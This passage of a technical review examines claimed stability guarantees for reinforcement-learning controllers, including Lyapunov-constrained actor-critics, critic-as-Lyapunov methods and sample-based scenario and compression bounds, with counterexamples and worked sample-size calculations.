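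On the cart-pole, for example, L is the expected sum of the current cost and the next five. Moving one step ahead drops the current cost from this sum and adds the cost six steps ahead. With α₃ = 1, the constraint then adds the current cost back, so only the average cost six steps ahead remains, which can't be negative. For an exact discounted critic with γ = 0.995, the remainder is 0.005 × L(s′, a′), which can't be negative either. λ falls only when the measured average is negative, so its fall must come from errors in the critic, such as estimates that lag behind an improving policy.

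(The discounted case assumes that the critic is trained on the policy's own next action. The article's formula instead uses the next action with the highest L. The average can then be negative for a policy that merely avoids the costliest actions.)

Other researchers have accepted the guarantee without questioning it. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts LAC and describes it as proven to learn policies with guaranteed stability. Variants of the method include *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019), which trains an additional network to disturb the system, and *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023), which adjusts the Lyapunov constraint during training.

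### LAC in simulation

The experiments support LAC better than the theorem does. Han and colleagues trained it ten times on each task, and it converged every time. On a cart-pole, a robot arm, a running half-cheetah and a swimming robot, its costs were similar to those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without a Lyapunov constraint. LAC found better policies than SAC on a four-legged robot.

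LAC and SAC differed most clearly on a simulated network of three genes that repress one another, where the agent had to make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. Han and colleagues tested policies from 20 random starting states. Every LAC run converged to the reference, whereas SAC runs diverged. On a second gene network, SAC runs kept oscillating around the reference.

LAC was also more robust to changes that were absent from training. It kept the cart-pole balanced when the pole's length changed, while SAC failed at every new length. Under sudden pushes of 80 to 150 newtons, LAC dropped the pole less often than both SAC and a classical linear controller. Before this comparison, Han and colleagues removed the SAC policies that had failed to converge, which, if anything, favored SAC.

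It is less clear that the Lyapunov constraint caused the improvement. Only the L(s′, a′) term in the constraint depends on the policy being trained, so each update lowers the predicted future cost, as in ordinary actor-critic training. On the cart-pole and the gene networks, LAC's critic estimated cost over only the next five steps, while SAC used a discounted value over the whole future. When Han and colleagues varied LAC's horizon on the cart-pole, shorter horizons gave more robust policies. The shorter horizon may therefore explain part of LAC's advantage on these tasks, though not on the four-legged robot, where LAC also used a discounted value.

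### A theorem for finitely many runs

The 2020 theorem requires an infinite amount of data, as its authors later acknowledged. In 2026, Han and colleagues proposed a version for M independent runs of T steps each. They limit the cost to a maximum c̄ and require the average of L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c over all the recorded steps to be at most −ε, for some positive ε. The theorem then states that the system is stable with probability at least

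1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂]²),

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄, b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄, and α₂ is the multiple of the cost that L may not exceed. The exponent γ, which is below 1, comes from an assumption about mixing, meaning how quickly the distribution of states approaches its long-run form. The distance between the two distributions, added up over the first T steps, must be at most 2T^γ.

This assumption excludes the systems that the theorem is meant to certify. Suppose the halving system starts at a random point between −1 and 1. Its long-run distribution puts all the probability exactly at zero, but after any finite number of steps the system has probability 0 of being exactly there. The distance between its distribution at each step and the long-run distribution is therefore always 2, the maximum under the article's measure. Over T steps the distances sum to 2T, which exceeds 2T^γ for every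 T above 1. The same is true of any system with a continuous spread of states that approaches its target without ever reaching it.

The theorem's other two conditions also contradict each other, so no set of runs can meet both. When the changes in L are summed along a run, the intermediate values cancel, so the average change can be as low as −ε only if L at the start is at least εT on average. L is at most α₂c̄, so T can be at most α₂c̄/ε. But the theorem also requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), which is larger than α₂c̄/ε for any T of at least 1.

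The gap is large in the cart-pole experiment, where Han and colleagues used 20 runs of 250 steps, with ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000. Their L includes a term of 0.01c, so α₂ is at least 0.01, and the theorem would require more than 150,000 steps per run. Even with runs of unlimited length, the formula would give 20 runs a probability of less than one in a billion, and reaching 95% would take more than 90 billion runs.

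The theory covers continuous states but only finitely many actions. In the experiment, the agent could push the cart left or right with 10 newtons, or not push it. The policy chose randomly among these three actions, giving each a positive probability. Stability requires the expected squared distance from the target to go to zero, but it couldn't, because the policy would occasionally push the cart even when the pole was perfectly balanced.

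In the plotted simulations, the new algorithm, L-REINFORCE, kept the pole upright and brought the cart to its target from several starting positions. REINFORCE, the classical algorithm it extends, left the cart away from the target and the pole oscillating. Han and colleagues also show that the two algorithms have nearly the same policy update. The intermediate values of L cancel, so L-REINFORCE minimises a run's total cost plus the value of L at the end of the run.

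### Lyapunov functions with small faults

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train a critic V with a three-part loss instead of training it to predict costs. The loss consists of the average amount by which V is negative, the average rate at which V rises, and the square of V at the target. The second part counts only rises, so a fall at one state can't offset a rise at another, as it can in LAC. The agent learns its task using PPO with an added penalty for actions after which V rises.

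A low loss on recorded states doesn't make V a Lyapunov function, and Chang and Gao don't claim that it does. They rely on a 2020 result by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, which allows V to stop decreasing in small regions. In the band of states where V is between c₁ and c₂, V must fall at a rate of more than aV, for some positive constant a, except in certain "holes", where it may rise, but only slowly. If the volume of each hole is at most ε, and ε is small enough, every run that starts with V below c₂ − r converges to the set where V is at most c₁ + r, and r shrinks to zero as ε does.

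This works because a run soon leaves a small hole, and V then falls by more than it rose there. The limit on ε keeps holes too small to contain a point where the system stands still. At such a point, the rate of change of V is zero, which is aV above the required maximum of −aV. If the sum of this rate and aV has Lipschitz constant K, a hole around the point extends at least aV/K in every direction. With a = 0.5, V = 1 and K = 10, that distance is 0.05.

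This is a theorem about stability, but applying it requires knowing the permitted hole size and searching for every hole. Chang and Gao propose searching on a grid whose spacing depends on the Lipschitz constant of V's rate of change. They report that the conditions hold for a drone with 12 state variables, where a grid with only ten cells per axis would have a trillion cells. They give neither the Lipschitz constant nor the permitted hole size. Volume is also a misleading measure of a hole's size in 12 dimensions, because a cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of only 10⁻¹².

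In simulation, the new method learned to fly the drone along a path, while LAC failed to learn a working controller. On a car-steering task, every method could follow the training path, but the new method did better on a path not used in training. On a pendulum, both LAC and the new method were stable in all the sampled runs. The plots of V for the pendulum and the car support these observations of the trained policies, but they are not a proof.

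### Learning the function from old data

Chang and Gao's critic has to learn from steps the current policy has just taken. If an earlier policy pushed the pendulum the wrong way and V rose, that doesn't show that V would rise under the current policy. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, make old data usable by giving the function the action as a second input, as in LAC. They compare L(s, a), where a is the recorded action, with L(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in the next state s′.

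They also require L to fall at a rate of at least μ. Without this requirement, a function that is zero everywhere would have a training loss of zero, although it certifies nothing. The requirement also keeps the loss above zero if the data include the target, where L is already at its minimum. Gill and Constantiescu therefore train with μ and propose the loss without μ as the stability certificate. But that loss is an average over stored steps, so a value of zero would show only that the conditions held at those steps.

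On a pendulum, Gill and Constantiescu's version of SAC learned faster than four other methods over ten random seeds, and in a sample run it settled closest to upright. Plots of its Lyapunov function showed fewer violations than those for LAC and for Chang and Gao's method. Gill and Constantiescu say their method would have the largest region of attraction of the three if the conditions on small faults were validated, but they don't validate them.

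### A proof with a sign error

Another group of methods aims to keep the system stable while the agent is learning. In 2015, Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha proposed adding a correction to the learned action to compensate for the networks' errors. Their proof uses the optimal value function V as the Lyapunov function and treats the correction as always lowering V. In *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021), Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin point out that the correction can also raise V, depending on which way V slopes at the current state.

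Their counterexample has two state variables. In its simplest form, x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₁ + u, where u is the action. For a cost of x₂² + u², the optimal value function is V = x₁² + x₂² and the optimal action is u = −x₂. For any action u, V changes at the rate 2x₂u. At the state (0, −1), the optimal action is 1, which makes V fall at a rate of 2.

The correction subtracts K|x|²/(1 + |x|²) from the action, where |x|² = x₁² + x₂². In this example, the agent has already learned the optimal policy, and this safety term makes it worse. With K = 3, the term subtracts 1.5 at (0, −1), which changes the action from 1 to −0.5, so V rises at a rate of 1.

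The system also fails to return to zero from some states, although it would return from every state under the optimal policy alone. At about (−2.62, 0), the corrected action is −2.62, which cancels −x₁, so the system stays where it is. A linear approximation shows that runs starting near this point also converge to it.

Osinenko and colleagues see no simple fix, because how fast V falls depends on how close the learned action is to the optimal one, and nobody knows in advance how well a given network can approximate the optimal policy. They prove a bound on the error of the critic's weights, but only for a system already stabilised by other means.

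### A controller in reserve

One earlier approach requires the critic to meet Lyapunov conditions at every step. The theorem in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (2020) assumes that suitable actions and critic weights always exist. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a reserve controller known to bring the system to its goal.

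At each step, CALF searches for critic weights that satisfy two conditions at the current state and action. The critic's value must be at least a fixed amount ν lower than at the last successful update, and it must lie between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. If the search succeeds, the agent takes the action selected using its critic; otherwise, the reserve controller acts.

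The theorem is that CALF always brings the system to the goal if the reserve controller does. Each successful update lowers the critic's value by at least ν, and the value can't go below zero, so a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1 allow at most 100 successful updates. After the last one, the reserve controller acts alone. The proof is valid however poor the critic is, and it covers every run during training. It doesn't show that learning improves on the reserve controller.

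The name "critic as Lyapunov function" is a little misleading, because the critic's weights change during the run. If the permitted multiples are 0.1 and 10, the critic's value for a robot at distance 1 can fall from 10 to 0.1 while the robot stands still. The reserve controller ensures progress, and the designer must have one that works from every state. Berkenkamp and colleagues require less, because their initial policy has to work only in a small region around the target.

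Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target within 30 seconds. A patch of difficult ground lay on the way, and the reserve controller did not account for it. Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target, had lower costs than the reserve controller, and learned to steer around the patch in its best episodes. SARSA, the standard method on which CALF builds, never reached the target, and a modified version did so only in some training runs. The theorem explains why CALF eventually reached the target, while the lower cost and the detour are experimental results.

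### Stability without the reserve controller

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, drops the reserve controller but assumes that the dynamics are known. The critic V(x, θ) depends on the state x and on parameters θ that change continuously during the run, so a change in either can make V fall. At every moment, the method chooses a change in θ that makes V fall fast enough and keeps θ within fixed limits. Osinenko proves that the state converges to the target if such a change always exists and some regularity conditions hold.

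An update to the critic that keeps V falling doesn't always exist, as a one-dimensional example in the article shows. The state changes at the rate x + u, the critic is V = θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the policy is u = −2θx. With θ = 0.75, the state shrinks and V falls. With θ = 0.1, the action is too weak and V rises at a rate of 0.16x². Only a decrease in θ could offset this rise, but θ is already at its lower limit. The method therefore can't get from θ = 0.1 to a critic that would stabilise the system, such as θ = 0.75, through updates that keep V falling.

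Osinenko tested a critic with 101 adjustable parameters on a cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons. All 600 runs, each from a sampled starting state, succeeded. The simulation had no friction, sensor noise or model error, and the cart could travel any distance. Compared with a controller that plans ahead with the same model, the method needed less computation but did worse on the control objective and took longer to settle. Osinenko treats the 600 runs as numerical evidence and gives a separate certificate only for a neighbourhood of the upright position.

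## What can random samples certify in place of a grid?

Random samples can show, in any number of dimensions, that a Lyapunov condition fails at no more than a small share of states, but not that these failures are harmless. A small share of a high-dimensional space can still be a wide region, and the system may pass through it on every run. Testing complete runs solves this problem by measuring directly how often runs fail, but then the designer no longer needs a Lyapunov function to estimate that rate.

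### A bound from passed tests

Suppose a designer has fixed a policy and a candidate v for a deterministic system. The designer draws N independent random states, runs the system for one step from each, and finds that v falls every time. The violation probability is the chance that another state drawn in the same way would break the condition. If it were above ε, all N states would pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting this equal to a small number β gives

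ε = ln(1/β)/N.

With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε, where β is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. For 10,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, ε is 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014. Reducing β to 10⁻⁹ raises ε only to 0.0021, but cutting ε to a tenth at the same β takes ten times as many samples.

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables or a Lipschitz constant, and the designer doesn't need the system's equations to use it. Long and colleagues tested their cart policies at a million random states. If those states were not used in training, the formula limits the probability of a violation to 0.000014.

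If k of the N states fail, the bound is the value of ε that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With 10 failures among 10,000 samples, ε rises from 0.0014 to about 0.0034.

### Why the samples must be new

The calculation assumes that the designer chose v before drawing the samples, but training adjusts v until the training states pass. A flexible enough network could fall at all 10,000 training states and rise everywhere else, giving it a violation probability of 1.

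*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) correctly fixes the policy and solver settings before drawing test episodes, and it draws those episodes independently of both training and model selection.

If a candidate fails, the designer can retrain it on the failing states, but the next test needs a new sample. To allow for up to 100 tests, the designer can use β/100 in each, which raises ε from 0.0014 to 0.0018. The gradient searches that Yang and colleagues use find violations faster than random draws, but a search that finds none gives no bound of this kind because the states it visits aren't a random sample.

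### Fitting and testing on the same samples

For convex problems, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove exactly how much it costs to reuse the samples. In their setting, each random sample limits the adjustable parameters to a convex set, and the designer picks the best parameters that satisfy all N limits. With d parameters, the chance that the result has a violation probability above ε is at most

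Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i).

This is the formula for a new test with d − 1 failures, so fitting d parameters weakens the guarantee as much as seeing d − 1 states fail in that test.

The reason is that at most d of the samples determine the solution. Campi and Garatti give the example of the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The strip has three parameters (slope, height and width), and three points determine it. Removing any of the other 1,647 points leaves the strip unchanged, so they act much like a new test. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points. For ten parameters, the same guarantee takes 2,942 samples, about two and a half times as many as a new test of a fixed function would need.

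The theorem covers a Lyapunov candidate that is a weighted sum of fixed functions, because the change in v over one step is then linear in the weights. A quadratic in 18 state variables, for example, has 171 weights. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula, by which 2(ln(1/β) + d)/ε samples are enough. For d = 171, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is about 37,000 samples.

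### Neural networks and compression

The convex theorem doesn't extend directly to neural networks. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of samples that can affect the solution is unbounded, however few parameters there are.

Kong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training a network normally and then freezing every layer except the last. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed functions, so a linear program can refit the weights on new random states. In every test, the network violated a condition at one or more of these states before the refit.

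*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also keeps the fitted part simple by using a linear barrier function of the encoded state. The parameter count includes only that linear function's parameters, so the theorem applies only if the encoder was fixed before the trajectories were drawn.

With compression bounds, the whole network can be trained on the samples. After training, the designer counts how many samples would have been enough to produce the same network. If training on 20 of 1,000 trajectories gives exactly the same network as training on all 1,000, the other 980 serve as evidence. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) bounds the violation probability using this count, k, together with N and β, and the designer doesn't need to know the distribution of the samples. The training procedure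 must satisfy a property called preference, which means that a subset that isn't enough to reproduce the result can't become enough when more data are added.

For large N, the bound approaches k/N. Garatti and Campi (2026) prove in *Learning by Compression* that a margin proportional to 1/√N above k/N is sufficient, which removes a factor of √(ln N) from the earlier result. The 1/√N rate is the same as for estimating the probability of a fixed event. The designer still has to keep k small, because the bound is useless for a network that needed most of its training data.

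*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) gives an algorithm that tracks k during training by keeping a list of trajectories. It adds a trajectory only when that trajectory has a larger loss than those already listed and would push the network in a conflicting direction. If some trajectories still break the conditions when training ends, the algorithm can discard the listed ones and train again, but the discarded trajectories also count towards k.

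### How wide can the violating region be?

Under uniform sampling, a violation probability of 0.0014 allows a violating cube that fills 0.14% of the space. This cube spans 4% of each axis in two dimensions, 33% in six and 69% in 18. The number of samples needed to rule out a violating cube of fixed width grows exponentially with dimension, as in the grid test. For a cube that spans 10% of each axis, the designer needs about 1,400 samples in two dimensions, 14 million in six and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in 18.

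The results of Kong and colleagues illustrate this. They use a million random states and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ on systems with known equations and random disturbances. The table's last column gives the widest cube of violating states that each bound allows if sampling is uniform.

| State variables | Bound on violation probability | Time | Widest cube, share of each axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 0.000056 | 30 s | 0.7% |
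| 3 | 0.00013 | 93 s | 5% |
| 4 | 0.000056 | 31 s | 9% |
| 5 | 0.000056 | 31 s | 14% |
| 10 | 0.00013 | 94 s | 41% |

For the five-variable system, Kong and colleagues also have a complete proof, which divides the space into cells and took about 32 hours. They have no such proof for the ten-variable system, for which they report a 0.999994 probability of reaching the goal without entering the unsafe set. They acknowledge that this figure holds only if the conditions are also true in the region the samples may have missed. It therefore isn't a bound on the system's real failure rate.

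### Why one-step tests don't cover a run

The states visited in a run don't follow the distribution that the designer sampled from. Suppose the halving system starts at a uniformly random point between −1 and 1. After ten steps, every run is within 1/1,024 of the target. That interval holds only 0.1% of the original distribution, so a bound of 0.0014 on the violating fraction allows the decrease condition to fail throughout it, and every run could reach a violating state. Stable systems typically concentrate states like this as they converge.

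Even if the distribution never changed, the bound would be too weak for long runs. The chance of a violation somewhere in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Over 1,000 steps this sum is 1,000 × 0.0014 = 1.4, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing the sum to 0.01 would take 1.4 million samples.

### Adding a Lipschitz constant

A designer who has a Lipschitz constant can extend each passed test to the states around it, as in the grid test. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a bound of this type that holds at every state. Its error shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples for two variables, 256 times as many for six and about a million times as many for 18. The paper's claim that the bound degrades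 gracefully in larger systems is hard to reconcile with this exponent.

Rickard and colleagues repeated an earlier Lipschitz-based method on a two-variable motor to measure how many samples it requires. The method needed 257,149 samples to certify, with 99% confidence, that the motor is always safe. On a four-variable system, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

Another option is the theorem behind Chang and Gao's critic, which allows small holes where the Lyapunov function v rises slowly. Random samples could in principle replace their grid search, because a bound on the total violating volume also bounds the volume of each hole. However, the certified region loses a margin of hε^(1/n) + gε at its edge, where n is the number of state variables and h and g are constants of the system. With 12 variables and ε = 0.0014, ε^(1/n) is 0.58, so the first term of the margin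 is still more than half of h. The samples also can't show that v rises slowly in a hole they missed.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Treating a complete run as one sample removes the need to add up probabilities over steps. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020), the designer draws random starting states, follows the system from each, and counts a run as a violation if the Lyapunov condition fails anywhere along it. If 10,000 new runs produce no violations, then with the same confidence as before, at most 0.14% of runs from the same starting distribution break the condition at some step.

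The drawback is that 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps take ten million steps. The bound also doesn't cover step 1,001, because the states where the runs end are distributed differently from the states where they began.

Boffi and colleagues prove that the violation probability of a function fitted to n trajectories falls roughly as k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot whose hand-tuned controller restores its stance after a random push. They trained the function on 50,000 trajectories and checked it on 10,000 others. Over 30 trials, the median 99%-confidence upper bound on the violation probability was 1.11%. A test without violations would have given a bound of 0.05%, so the learned function must have failed on some test runs. When they instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for testing, the bound was 1.99%.

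They also show how to extend such a bound to every state outside a ball around the target. If the violating starting states have a small enough total volume, they can't fill a ball of a certain radius, so every state far enough inside the region has a non-violating state nearby. If trajectories that start close together also stay close, the Lyapunov function must fall everywhere except in a ball around the target. Shrinking that ball to radius ζ takes a number of trajectories proportional to kζ^(−2p) for p state variables. For ζ = 0.1, the ζ^(−2p) factor is 10⁴ with two variables and 10¹² with six. Boffi and colleagues say that this exponential growth is unavoidable without more structure. Assuming that nearby trajectories stay close is also stronger than assuming Lyapunov stability, so the designer has to assume much of what the test was supposed to establish.

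### Measuring failures directly

A designer who can run the system from random starting states can count the runs that fail. Lin and Bansal (2023) do this in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* for three simulated vehicles that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. A neural network proposes a set of safe starting states and a policy. Lin and Bansal sample states from the set, run the policy from each, and use the number of collisions as k in the formula for k failures.

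They chose β = 10⁻¹⁶. A set with a guaranteed safety level of 99.999% had a volume of 0.56 in their units. Accepting a few collisions in the sample lowered the level to 99.974% and raised the volume to 0.81. Comparing many sets on the same sample weakens the confidence, but with such a small β, even a thousand comparisons would leave a total error probability of only 10⁻¹³.

Conformal prediction gives similar bounds by ranking runs by a score, such as how close the vehicles came to a collision. If 999 test runs and one future run are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the worst, so the probability that the future run is worse than all the test runs is at most 1/1,000.

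That figure is an average over all the test sets the designer might have drawn. For the test set actually drawn, the limit is 0.014 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. Lin and Bansal prove that the standard form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives each type of bound from the other. The choice between them is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

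### What a Lyapunov function still adds

Rickard and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data. They trained neural certificates for reaching a goal, avoiding an unsafe set, and doing both, and they also checked directly whether each run had the property. Each test used 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵.

| Property | State variables | Bound with certificate | Bound from direct check | Time with certificate | Time for direct check |
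|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 4.4 h | 2.5 s |
| Avoid the unsafe set | 2 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 2.1 h | 6.0 s |
| Both | 2 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 4.1 h | 6.0 s |
| Avoid the unsafe set | 8 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Avoid a larger unsafe set | 2 | 0.387 | 0.038 | 9.0 h | 4.4 s |

The direct check gave a smaller bound every time. In the last row, some runs entered the unsafe set, and the measured failure rate was 0.013. The certificate's bound was 30 times as high, because the algorithm had to discard many trajectories before the rest met its conditions.

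A certificate's conditions can fail on a safe run, so it can't be expected to give a better estimate of the failure rate, but it has other uses. Boffi and colleagues used a learned Lyapunov function to adjust a pendulum's controller during a run, and the pendulum stayed near its target even when they made an unknown disturbance ten times stronger. A safety filter can also use a function of the state, but not a failure rate, to determine which actions to block.

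*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. The designer runs the task controller with the filter switched on and counts the unsafe runs. The bound then applies to the controller and filter together, however inaccurate the learned certificate is.

### When the system or its starting states change

These bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the distribution of starting states changes but no state becomes more than ten times as likely, the violation probability can rise at most tenfold, from 0.0014 to 0.014. If the robot starts in places that the test never covered, the test gives no bound. Even if the distribution stays the same, the violations may all come from a small group of starting states, and a user who always starts there could see a failure every time.

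A change in the dynamics is harder to handle. A million simulated runs bound the failure rate only in the simulator, and a real robot with slipping wheels has different dynamics. Testing on the real robot avoids this problem, but causes real failures during the tests. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 10,000 test runs will include about ten failures.

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* warns that a certificate trained on stored data may fail at states that only later policies reach. It therefore adds states from the whole region and states that a gradient search flags as likely violations. To get a valid bound on each policy, the designer must draw a new sample after every update. Over 1,000 updates with 10,000 runs each, the bound for every policy is 0.0021 at a joint confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, but the tests take ten million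 runs in total.
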